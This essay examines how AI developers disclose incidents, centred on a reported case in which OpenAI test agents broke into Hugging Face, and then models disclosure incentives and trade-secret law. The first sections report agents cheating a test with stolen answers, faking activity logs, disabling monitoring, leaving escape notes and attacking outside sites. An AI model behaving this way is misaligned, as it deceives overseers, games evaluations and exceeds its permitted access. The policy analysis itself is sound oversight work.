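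Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Because the threshold is so high and filings are confidential, legislators can't tell whether a developer had nothing to report or failed to report.

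### Whether SB 53 required a report

In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded more tentatively that the law arguably did not require a report. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident need an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so those three don't apply. That leaves the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions one at a time.

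Arnold and Llerena thought the models may have met the condition of using deceptive techniques against their developer, since they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may just have used every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reported that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later studied the agents' behavior with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes it considerably easier to show that the condition was met, at least if OpenAI's staff or monitors relied on the faked entries.

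The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read the law as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena considered the condition arguably met because the test was meant to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading seems better, because the law excludes tests designed to produce the behavior, and OpenAI had not set out to see whether its models would deceive it. A developer could still bring the attack within the exclusion by describing "this behavior" broadly, as breaking through computer security by any available means.

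The last condition is that the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena found the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They accept that a model able to hack on its own can do more harm, but most other improvements to a model also increase the harm it can do.

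The law's text can be read more broadly than that. An incident can demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe without coming close to causing one, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. That statement would make it somewhat harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack showed no material increase in risk. The company could reply that dangerous actions are not necessarily catastrophic, and a court might agree.

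Snow gave his answer on August 10, 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports. The state therefore judged the attack without the public evidence about the faked logs or OpenAI's fuller account of the warning signs. Arnold and Llerena object to this circularity. A filing might not have helped much here, because the form requires only a short statement and the July 21 post was already longer.

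So OpenAI probably did not break SB 53's reporting duty, though its position is weaker than it looked in July. Even if OpenAI read the duty as narrowly as possible, California learned the main facts from the company's public announcement. OpenAI seems to have accepted that the law had a gap. On August 21 it asked the state to extend the law to models in training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

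### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including all those on when it learned of the attack, any earlier intrusions by its agents and any staff concerns about safeguards. They warned that failing to preserve them could bring court sanctions, and they demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

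The attorneys general had little to work from except public reporting and what OpenAI had published. They quoted Reuters' sources, who said that an agent had left notes on escaping the company's constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. They also used the wording of OpenAI's voluntary statements to define two of the categories of documents they requested. One category repeats the July 28 description of models using exposed login details, and the other repeats the July 21 description of the test.

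OpenAI had blocked only one test, ExploitGym, on July 20, but the letter asked for an end to all tests of that kind. Such tests can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but they are also how developers learn what their models can do. A developer that stopped running them would have less to tell any government.

### The August reports

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 is the most candid document in the case. It is the source of most of what is known about the missed warnings, including the June 27 advice to let the test continue, which is embarrassing for the company. It also describes the attack on OpenAI's own systems, although that attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

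The report came five weeks after the first statement. Reconstructing what hundreds of agents had done must have taken much of that time, and OpenAI gave interim updates on its blog and at the Black Hat security conference. But OpenAI did not need five weeks to learn that it had opened a security incident on July 5. It could have disclosed this in July and said that the significance was uncertain, so there is a fair case that OpenAI delayed disclosing the incident. The case is weaker for the May observation, which investigators may have had to find in another team's records.

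OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The report therefore doesn't explain who made which decisions in June and July, or why the people who saw the message board didn't reach the people in charge.

METR and Redwood Research published their findings the same day. They counted about 1,200 agents that found the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The period begins a month after staff first saw an agent on the internet and ends six days before the alert that led to the discovery. The researchers could study the agents in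 detail but not test OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what staff knew and when remained an open question.

These limits were less misleading than narrowing would have been, because the researchers disclosed them and readers could see what was missing. There may also have been a good reason for them, since METR and Redwood specialize in how models behave, and judging a company's security department takes other skills. But a company whose agents have just broken into another firm can expect lawsuits, so it has an obvious interest in not commissioning a finding that its managers were at fault. Either reason would have led to the same terms, so readers can't infer OpenAI's motive from the terms alone.

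### Further incidents

More cases later came to light. Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. If OpenAI knew about the incident in July or August, it seriously narrowed its public accounts by leaving it out. If the company found it later in its logs, or learned of it from reporters, the fault was in its monitoring. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

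In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Early in October it reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone's (2026) Associated Press article, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Volunteering such unflattering information while under investigation counts as candor. The disclosures may still have been late, depending on when OpenAI found out.

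The company also says it has created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from its instructions or goals. The framework's usefulness to officials will depend on how soon it requires OpenAI to disclose misalignment and who decides what behavior qualifies. In August, OpenAI announced that when the most serious kind of alert goes off, its responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule should prevent a repeat of June 27, but it doesn't limit how long the company can wait before telling a government.

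### The subpoena and the complaint

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out his side of the case, and no court has ruled on it.

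Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta writes that since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

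Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas only with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes a later passage in which he says the company "failed to substantially comply".

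The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up related profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the ordered changes and the loss of profits are probably the larger threat.

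An OpenAI spokesperson described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, in a statement that *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes from CNBC. The spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said that California's lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep sharing information.

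Much of this is fair. OpenAI published more about its failure than any law is known to have required, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breakouts of their own. Bonta says he got the figure of 80 from OpenAI, which supports the company's claim to have shared information. Only 47 days passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit. Companies often hand over documents in stages and negotiate about scope, and messages to affected organizations may describe security weaknesses that they would want redacted. But most of what the spokesperson listed was information for the public or for victims, and the complaint is about what the company gave investigators.

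The gap between 80 and 27 is hard to judge without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. OpenAI may have left out only trivial cases, or it may have left out some that mattered or that it was still checking. Publishing the total alongside the 27 would have avoided the suspicion. OpenAI was candid in giving government investigators the total, but if it refused them the details, it narrowed what it told them. SB 53 probably would not have required those details either, since its loss-of-control category covers only cases in which someone dies or is hurt.

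If Bonta's description of the subpoena answers is accurate, it is stronger evidence of narrowing than anything OpenAI published. Blog posts and messages to outsiders contain only what a company has chosen to disclose. They can't show what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27 or why the test continued, and the outside researchers had agreed not to examine those questions. The correspondence between OpenAI and Bonta's office would show whether the company was refusing to hand over internal records or still preparing them.

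The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came before its conversation with Hugging Face. Bonta may have simplified the sequence, or OpenAI may have told his office something different from what it published. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the earlier signs, so he too leaves open whether it knew.

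### What other developers may conclude

Lawyers at other companies can draw two conflicting lessons from this lawsuit. The first is that a developer that answers a subpoena with blog posts should expect its partial answers to become a separate grievance, as OpenAI's did. Bonta argues that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's lack of transparency, and he uses this to support his request for a court order.

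But the most damaging number in the complaint, 80, came from OpenAI. Bonta could have sued over the Hugging Face attack alone, because OpenAI had admitted responsibility for it in July. He used the number to argue that the attack was part of a pattern. News outlets reported it the same day. Whatever OpenAI expected when it gave investigators the number, they were able to publish it and use it in court. Fuller answers might have prevented the lawsuit or given Bonta 80 detailed examples to include in it.

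A developer could also avoid the problem by not counting its containment failures. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no such failures but could still have had some. Meta has since disclosed one. A company that kept no count would have had no figure to give Bonta, and if it had also said nothing in public, he might not have thought to ask.

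## When holding back pays

AI developers do not disclose everything they know. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a company will volunteer bad news about itself. They began with an argument that a seller facing rational buyers would disclose everything, even if no law required it. The reasons this argument fails for AI developers help explain why they delay, narrow or shade what they disclose, or avoid looking for bad news at all.

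### Why silence should look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven, and so the seller can do no better than give the true number.

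In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples was a firm and its regulator.

To apply this to AI, suppose a developer's evidence about a new model's safety can be scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. Officials make their best estimate of the score from what the developer tells them, and the developer wants that estimate to be as high as possible. If every developer kept quiet, officials would estimate 0.5, the average. Developers above 0.5 would then gain by showing their evidence. Once they did, only those below 0.5 would be silent, and officials would lower their estimate for a silent developer to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by speaking, which would lower the estimate to 0.125, and so on.

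Economists call this process unraveling, and it cannot stop at any cutoff above zero. If everyone below some level T stayed silent, officials would estimate T/2 for the silent group, so a developer just under T would rather show its evidence.

Governments would hardly need to require reporting if unraveling worked reliably. Grossman concluded roughly this for cases where disclosure is free, but he warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly and urged readers to treat the policy conclusion with great caution. Evidence from consumer markets supports his warning. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), makers of healthy foods tend to label them voluntarily while makers of unhealthy ones often do not, and AI sellers can similarly choose which benchmark results to publish.

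### Where the argument fails for AI developers

Unraveling depends on these conditions:

- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- Officials know that the developer has the evidence.
- Officials can check whatever the developer tells them.
- Officials can also tell whether it has told them everything.
- Officials assume the worst about anything missing and can act on that assumption.

Disclosure carries risks for developers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), an early proposal for reporting dangerous AI abilities to the US government, lists the same concerns as Kolt and colleagues and adds the risk of leaks through poor security elsewhere. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) found that companies selling AI systems to public agencies had similar concerns about intellectual property, competitors and public-records laws.

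Officials often don't know what evidence exists. They can be fairly sure that a developer tested a model before releasing it, but they can't be sure whether its staff noticed something odd in the logs of an internal experiment. Many of the vendors in *Disclosure or Marketing?* said they were unable to answer agencies' questions because they had built their products on other companies' models. A developer that trained the model itself has much less of an excuse, though it can still plausibly say it never ran a particular test.

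Grossman contrasted a claim that is easy to check, the weight of a diamond, with one that is not, a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Similarly, a government can check "the model failed 12 of 40 tests" more easily than "we judge the risk to be low".

Even if officials can check every statement, they may not know what is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that in his basic game the buyer could verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He then limited the number of facts the buyer could take in, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favorable ones. A two-page summary of a risk assessment gives a developer the same opportunity. If the company ran 50 comparable tests and has room for five, officials should expect to see the five best results. They can infer that the other 45 were no better than the worst of those five, but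 not how much worse.

METR's statements about redacted material are one partial remedy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses another, which is to have assessors work inside a developer and to limit what the developer may cut from their public reports. Under limits like those Dario Amodei proposed, the developer could redact legally privileged, commercially sensitive or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. The same limits would be useful for reports to governments.

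The last condition may be the least realistic. A buyer who suspects the worst can offer less money, but an official usually needs evidence before ordering a company to do anything, and silence is weak evidence. Officials may therefore suspect the worst, as Grossman and Milgrom expected, and still treat a silent developer much like any other, which leaves the developer with little reason to speak.

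### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. For example, competitors might use the information against the company. Zhu explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015) that Verrecchia assumed this cost was the same whether the news was good or bad.

Suppose the cost is 0.2, meaning that a developer would accept an estimate 0.2 lower to avoid it. Developers above some cutoff T disclose and those below stay silent. A developer exactly at T must be indifferent between the two. If it discloses, it gets T − 0.2. If it stays silent, officials give it the average of the silent group, which is T/2. So:

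T − 0.2 = T/2, which gives T = 0.4.

Officials estimate 0.2 for any developer that stays silent, and disclosing lowers a developer's figure by 0.2. A developer at 0.3 would be left with 0.1 if it disclosed, which is less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent, so it stays silent. A developer at 0.5 would be left with 0.3, so it discloses.

Officials can no longer assume that a silent developer has the worst evidence, because some developers with middling evidence would gain too little from revealing it to justify exposing their secrets. Officials therefore underestimate the safety of a silent developer at 0.39 and overestimate that of one at 0.05. Overestimating is the dangerous error, because officials can't tell the least safe developer from those that are silent only to protect their secrets.

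This explains narrowing, where a developer leaves out a finding because revealing it would be expensive. Its stated reason, that the details would help rivals, may be true. In this example the cutoff is twice the cost. If confidentiality rules cut the cost from 0.2 to 0.05, the cutoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 without any penalties. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody would disclose.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, points out that companies would prefer a binding commitment never to disclose. Disclosure helps the safer developers at the expense of the others, so the average estimate is 0.5 whatever developers do. But 60% of developers pay 0.2 to disclose, which is an average loss of 0.12 per developer across the industry. A developer that lobbies against reporting therefore isn't necessarily hiding anything unusually bad.

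Verrecchia assumed that disclosure does the same harm to a firm whatever it reveals. That fits AI poorly, because the most alarming findings can also be the most harmful for a developer to report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gave the example of a model that can infer classified nuclear information. Producing that result might expose someone to criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, although the legal questions are new. Similarly, a method that doubles the speed of research is both a warning for officials and a valuable secret. If confidentiality rules removed only the ordinary harms of disclosure, developers could report the moderately alarming findings and still withhold the worst.

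### Waiting out a lead

The cost of disclosing a secret can fall over time. Zhu notes that the cutoff for disclosure then falls too, which may help explain why companies report some results late. If the cost drops from 0.2 to 0.05 over six months because rivals have worked out the same method, the cutoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Developers between those two cutoffs will be silent at first and speak later, so they delay disclosure rather than narrow it. Some developers above 0.4 may also wait for the cost to fall.

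Suppose a finding would reveal a training method that gives a developer a six-month lead worth $10 million a month, and a report to the government has a 25% chance of leaking to rivals. Reporting today has an expected cost of $15 million. Each month of waiting reduces that cost by $2.5 million, until it reaches zero after six months. If the government has a 5% chance each month of discovering the finding itself, waiting another month pays unless being caught would cost the developer more than $50 million.

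Delay is attractive when a developer's lead is short because there is less time to be caught. Over six months, the chance of being caught is about 26%. Protecting a ten-year lead this way would mean keeping quiet for ten years, and somebody would almost certainly find out. AI developers' leads often last months, so many developers could expect to go undetected until rivals catch up, when being candid would no longer put them at a disadvantage. But the months before rivals catch up are also when a government has the best chance to prepare.

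Zhu suggests that companies may also delay bad news in the hope that good news will offset it. A developer that expects to fix a flaw within weeks would prefer to report the flaw and the fix together.

### When officials cannot tell whether evidence exists

A company may withhold information even when disclosing it would not reduce its earnings. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

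Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a developer has no evidence. Out of 100 developers, 50 then have none, and the best estimate of their safety is 0.5. The other 50 have evidence, and those below a cutoff T keep it to themselves. That makes 50T developers, with an average safety of T/2. Officials can't separate the two groups, so they give every silent developer the average:

(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T)

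A developer at the cutoff is indifferent when this average equals T. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 21 of the 50 developers with evidence stay silent. Their average safety is about 0.21, but officials assume it is 0.41. Officials also put the 50 developers with no evidence at 0.41, when they would otherwise have put them at 0.5. An honest developer with nothing to report would therefore benefit from being able to prove it, perhaps by letting an auditor search its records.

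This also explains why developers might narrow what they tell governments in a way that looks like ignorance. California's legislators already face this doubt about incident reports, and a developer with a bad incident would benefit from it. Reducing the doubt helps a great deal. If officials thought there was only a 10% chance that a developer had no evidence, the cutoff would fall to 0.24.

Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the companies have received any information. Mandatory tests, complete logs and employees who are free to talk can have the same effect on AI developers, even if officials never see the results directly.

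Officials' doubt about whether a developer has anything to report explains silence about accidents better than silence about routine tests. Officials know that developers test their models before release, but they don't know when an agent will next escape from a test environment. Smith makes a similar distinction among ordinary companies. When managers obviously have the information, the cost of disclosing it is the likelier reason for their silence. Doubt about whether the information exists better explains silence in cases like drug trials, whose results arrive at unpredictable times.

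### When nobody can check the claim

So far we have assumed that the developer can keep quiet but cannot lie. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied what happens when an informed party can say anything it likes, which economists call cheap talk. If the developer always wants officials to have a higher estimate of safety, they should ignore what it says, because every developer would choose whatever words sounded safest. Smith starts from this case in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*.

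Talk becomes informative when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose the developer wants officials to think it is 0.1 safer than it is. It wants to avoid restrictions, but doesn't want officials so reassured that they stop helping with its security or feel deceived later. It still can't credibly give an exact number. If officials believed exact numbers, a developer with a safety level of 0.5 would report 0.6. Once officials learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.7.

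A vaguer statement can survive. Let the developer say only that its safety is "below m" or "above m". Officials respond with the middle of the range, which is m/2 for the lower message and (1 + m)/2 for the upper one. A developer exactly at m wants an estimate of m + 0.1, and it is indifferent between the messages only if that lies halfway between the two responses:

m + 0.1 = 1/4 + m/2, which gives m = 0.3.

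The credible messages are therefore "below 0.3", which leads to an estimate of 0.15, and "above 0.3", which leads to 0.65. Three messages would not work, because the algebra in *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) implies that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the three ranges would take up more than 1.2 (0 + 0.4 + 0.8), and the whole scale is only 1.

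The reassuring message is much vaguer than the worrying one because it covers 70% of the scale. A developer at 0.35 and a developer at 0.95 both say "above 0.3", and officials put both at 0.65. Shading can therefore benefit the developer at 0.35, whose claim is true but makes its model look considerably safer than it believes the model is. Officials know how the message is used, so their estimates are right on average, but they can't tell which developer needs their attention. The safest developer loses too, because nobody would believe a more precise claim from it.

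Sobel and Crawford found that communication improves as the two sides' interests converge. In this example, a bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more would allow none that carried any information.

A second audience can also make a company more honest. Smith describes a 1994 model by Frank Gigler in which a company would like investors to think demand is strong and competitors to think it is weak. Neither audience could believe what the company said in private, but a public statement can be informative because exaggerating to one audience hurts the company with the other. AI developers have a similar conflict, since investors want powerful models and officials worry about them. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and it could hardly have told officials the opposite in public. Confidential reports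 lack this check, so although they are still likely to be better for facts that officials can verify, they may be worse for broad judgments about risk.

Grossman proposed warranties as a different solution for claims that buyers can't check. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm its model causes, which would cost little if the model were as safe as the developer claimed. This works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

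### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

In the examples above, the developer already has its evidence, but a developer also chooses how much to look for. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what companies know, but that companies learn more about their products' risks when they may withhold bad results.

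The example with an even chance of no evidence shows why. A developer that has not run a test gets an estimate of 0.41 from officials. If it runs the test and may hide the result, it discloses anything above 0.41 and otherwise stays silent and still gets 0.41. The estimate it gets then averages 0.59, so the test is worth about 0.17 to it. If a perfectly enforced law requires it to report every result, officials know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they estimate 0.5. Testing also gives 0.5 on average, because good and bad results cancel out, so the developer would be paying for a test with no expected gain.

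A government may have to choose between more testing with the worst results hidden and less testing with everything disclosed, because having to disclose results gives developers their clearest economic reason not to test.

Developers have less reason to avoid a test when they want the results for themselves. They may need to know whether a model will embarrass them in front of customers, and they can often fix the problems they find. A reporting duty most discourages tests that are unlikely to help a product and likely to produce something reportable, such as a search for signs that an internal model is deceiving its developer.

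Economists also disagree about whether less testing would be a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much information-gathering, and that sellers should have to disclose. Some of what they learn only changes the price and has no value to society. Safety tests usually have social value because they can prevent harm. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure weakens when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate. Developers are usually in that position, since their researchers often have suspicions before they run a test. A government could avoid much of the problem by requiring specific tests as well as reports, but it would have to know which tests to require.

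### Putting the costs together

*Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing even when the law requires it. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a seller that withholds information pays damages if an auditor, reporter or investigator catches it.

A simple version of the rule for an AI developer is that candor pays when:

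cost of reporting < chance of discovery × (fine + other costs of exposure)

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost secrets, legal exposure and delayed sales. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the government will find out and fine it $1 million. Reporting has the lower expected cost only if being found out would cost the developer more than about $167 million ($50 million divided by 0.3), or about $166 million beyond the fine.

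| Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Fine | Other exposure costs needed for candor to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 30% | $1 million | $166 million |
| $50 million | 30% | $10 million | $157 million |
| $50 million | 60% | $1 million | $82 million |
| $10 million | 30% | $1 million | $32 million |

Multiplying the fine by ten makes little difference, but doubling the chance of discovery halves the fine needed. Cutting the cost of reporting helps even more in this example. Governments could do that by, for instance, giving lighter penalties to companies that report themselves.

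The $166 million need not all result from keeping quiet. When the government discovers an incident, the developer may suffer much of the $50 million loss it was trying to avoid. The additional damage from its silence, such as lost contracts or a harsher lawsuit, then needs to be only about $116 million. If the secret has already lost its value by then, the additional damage needs to be the full $166 million.

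The chance of discovery varies widely from one event to another. By the time OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, discovery was nearly certain, and the company would have gained very little by staying silent. Its prompt announcement is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an accident that left traces only in its own logs.

The rule also suggests that developers will prefer the form of withholding that is hardest to prove. Investigators can show that a report never arrived much more easily than they can show that one was worded too mildly. Higher fines for failing to report could therefore lead developers to file more reports but also to shade more of what they say in them.

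### Conscience, staff and reputation

Real companies disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma on earnings forecasts. It found that voluntary disclosure models couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad results. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they wait.

Conscience is another likely reason. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Between them are people who can lie but lose something by doing so. Many people mind telling a lie more than leaving something out. That would make outright lies rarer than the cheap-talk model suggests but do less to prevent narrowing and shading.

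Employees make it riskier for a developer to stay silent. If 100 people know about a finding and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them will is about 63%. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* said that AI companies' employees had no whistleblower protection and that many had signed nondisclosure agreements. SB 53 has since protected some of them. A developer can reduce this risk by telling fewer employees about a finding, but then fewer can work on the problem.

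Developers also deal with the same officials repeatedly. A company caught shading one report can expect officials to trust its later reports less, which may hurt it more than any fine. But repeated dealings can also discourage candor if officials respond to each frank report by demanding more the next time, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect.

Treating a developer as one person is perhaps the largest simplification. A safety researcher may think discovery is likely and care about the harm regardless. A lawyer may see every report as evidence that a future plaintiff could use, and an executive with a launch next month may have left the company before anyone finds out. The decision can depend on which of them has to sign the report, and sometimes nobody makes a decision. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that other staff had found the agents' message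 board, so they could not decide whether to report it. A larger penalty could have helped only by giving the company a reason, well before July, to make sure that such news reached its leaders.

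## Trade secrets and public-records requests

A developer that wants to tell officials little can justify it with an argument about property:

- Reports about a model's safety contain trade secrets.
- Anyone can request the documents that a government holds.
- A secret that becomes public loses its value.
- So the developer should tell the government as little as it can.

The premise that publication destroys a secret is hard to dispute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued in a lawsuit against California that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The other premises are weaker. Many safety reports can serve their purpose without revealing a trade secret, and several laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. The conclusion also depends on telling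 an agency being the same as telling the public, which it usually isn't.

### How much the definition covers

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The company must keep it secret, for instance through security measures and confidentiality agreements, and the secrecy must give the company a commercial advantage. Model weights and new algorithms easily qualify. Training data, system prompts, computing power, research ideas, business strategy and the knowledge that an approach does not work can also qualify.

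Hattingh adds that a developer's pursuit or achievement of a capability could itself be a trade secret. Suppose an unreleased model can run a month-long research project without help. Rivals who knew this could invest in the same goal with more confidence, even if they learned nothing about the method. A government would also want to know about the capability. But the secret may not last long, since it ends when the developer releases the model or announces the result.

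AI companies depend on trade-secret protection more than most companies do. Copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a description of a new algorithm. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points out that much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power, management and know-how, which only trade-secret law protects. Unlike patent rights, trade-secret rights end when the information is published. Musser also notes that even general information about how a company collects data can help an attacker plant corrupted material online for the company's next model to learn from.

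Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they disclose, but courts are more willing to protect specific information, such as a recipe or manufacturing instructions, than general descriptions, which give rivals less to copy. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new method for filtering its training data. The company can say that it filters the data without revealing the method.

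The same reasoning applies to most safety reports. A developer can tell California that an agent escaped from a test environment, and why that matters, without describing how it trained the agent. The summaries of internal-use risk can be similarly general. The European reports are more likely to contain real secrets, because the developer must explain the chain of events and the root cause, which may be an unusual training method.

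### Overclaiming

A broad definition also helps companies that have other reasons for keeping quiet. Often nobody knows whether something is a trade secret until a court decides, and until then a company has a strong incentive to claim that it is, even when the claim is doubtful. Hattingh lists earlier claims of this kind about fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity and the algorithms that courts use in sentencing.

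Hattingh was writing about draft bills in four states, but the main complaint still applies to the redactions that SB 53 allows in published safety documents. Without a procedure for testing those redactions, the state in effect presumes they are valid.

Permission to redact information from public documents does not excuse a developer from including relevant facts in its confidential reports to the state. But company lawyers who have spent months arguing that a test method is too valuable to publish may, out of habit, leave it out of those reports too.

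### FOIA and *Argus Leader*

Companies have long used the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to learn about their competitors, so developers have some reason to worry about requests. Exemption 4, one of the act's nine exemptions, covers trade secrets and a wider class of confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtains from someone outside the government, so a developer doesn't have to show that its report contains a trade secret to qualify.

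The exemption became considerably stronger in 2019. For decades, courts had generally required evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for each store's food-stamp revenue. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, so a careful developer would get one in writing.

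Exemption 4 still has gaps. In a 2023 case about the suppliers of a drug used in executions, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release would have commercial consequences. By the same logic, an account of how an agent broke into another company's servers might not count as commercial, even if publishing it would drive away the developer's customers. The exemption also does not clearly cover results from officials' own tests of a model, because the agency did not obtain those results from the developer. And an agency that withholds part of a document must normally release any other part it can reasonably separate.

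Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act comes close to requiring it. Under the Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets or similar confidential information without legal authority commits a crime and faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. Prosecutions are rare, so developers probably get more practical protection from the procedure for handling requests. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential. The company can object, and since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to stop the release.

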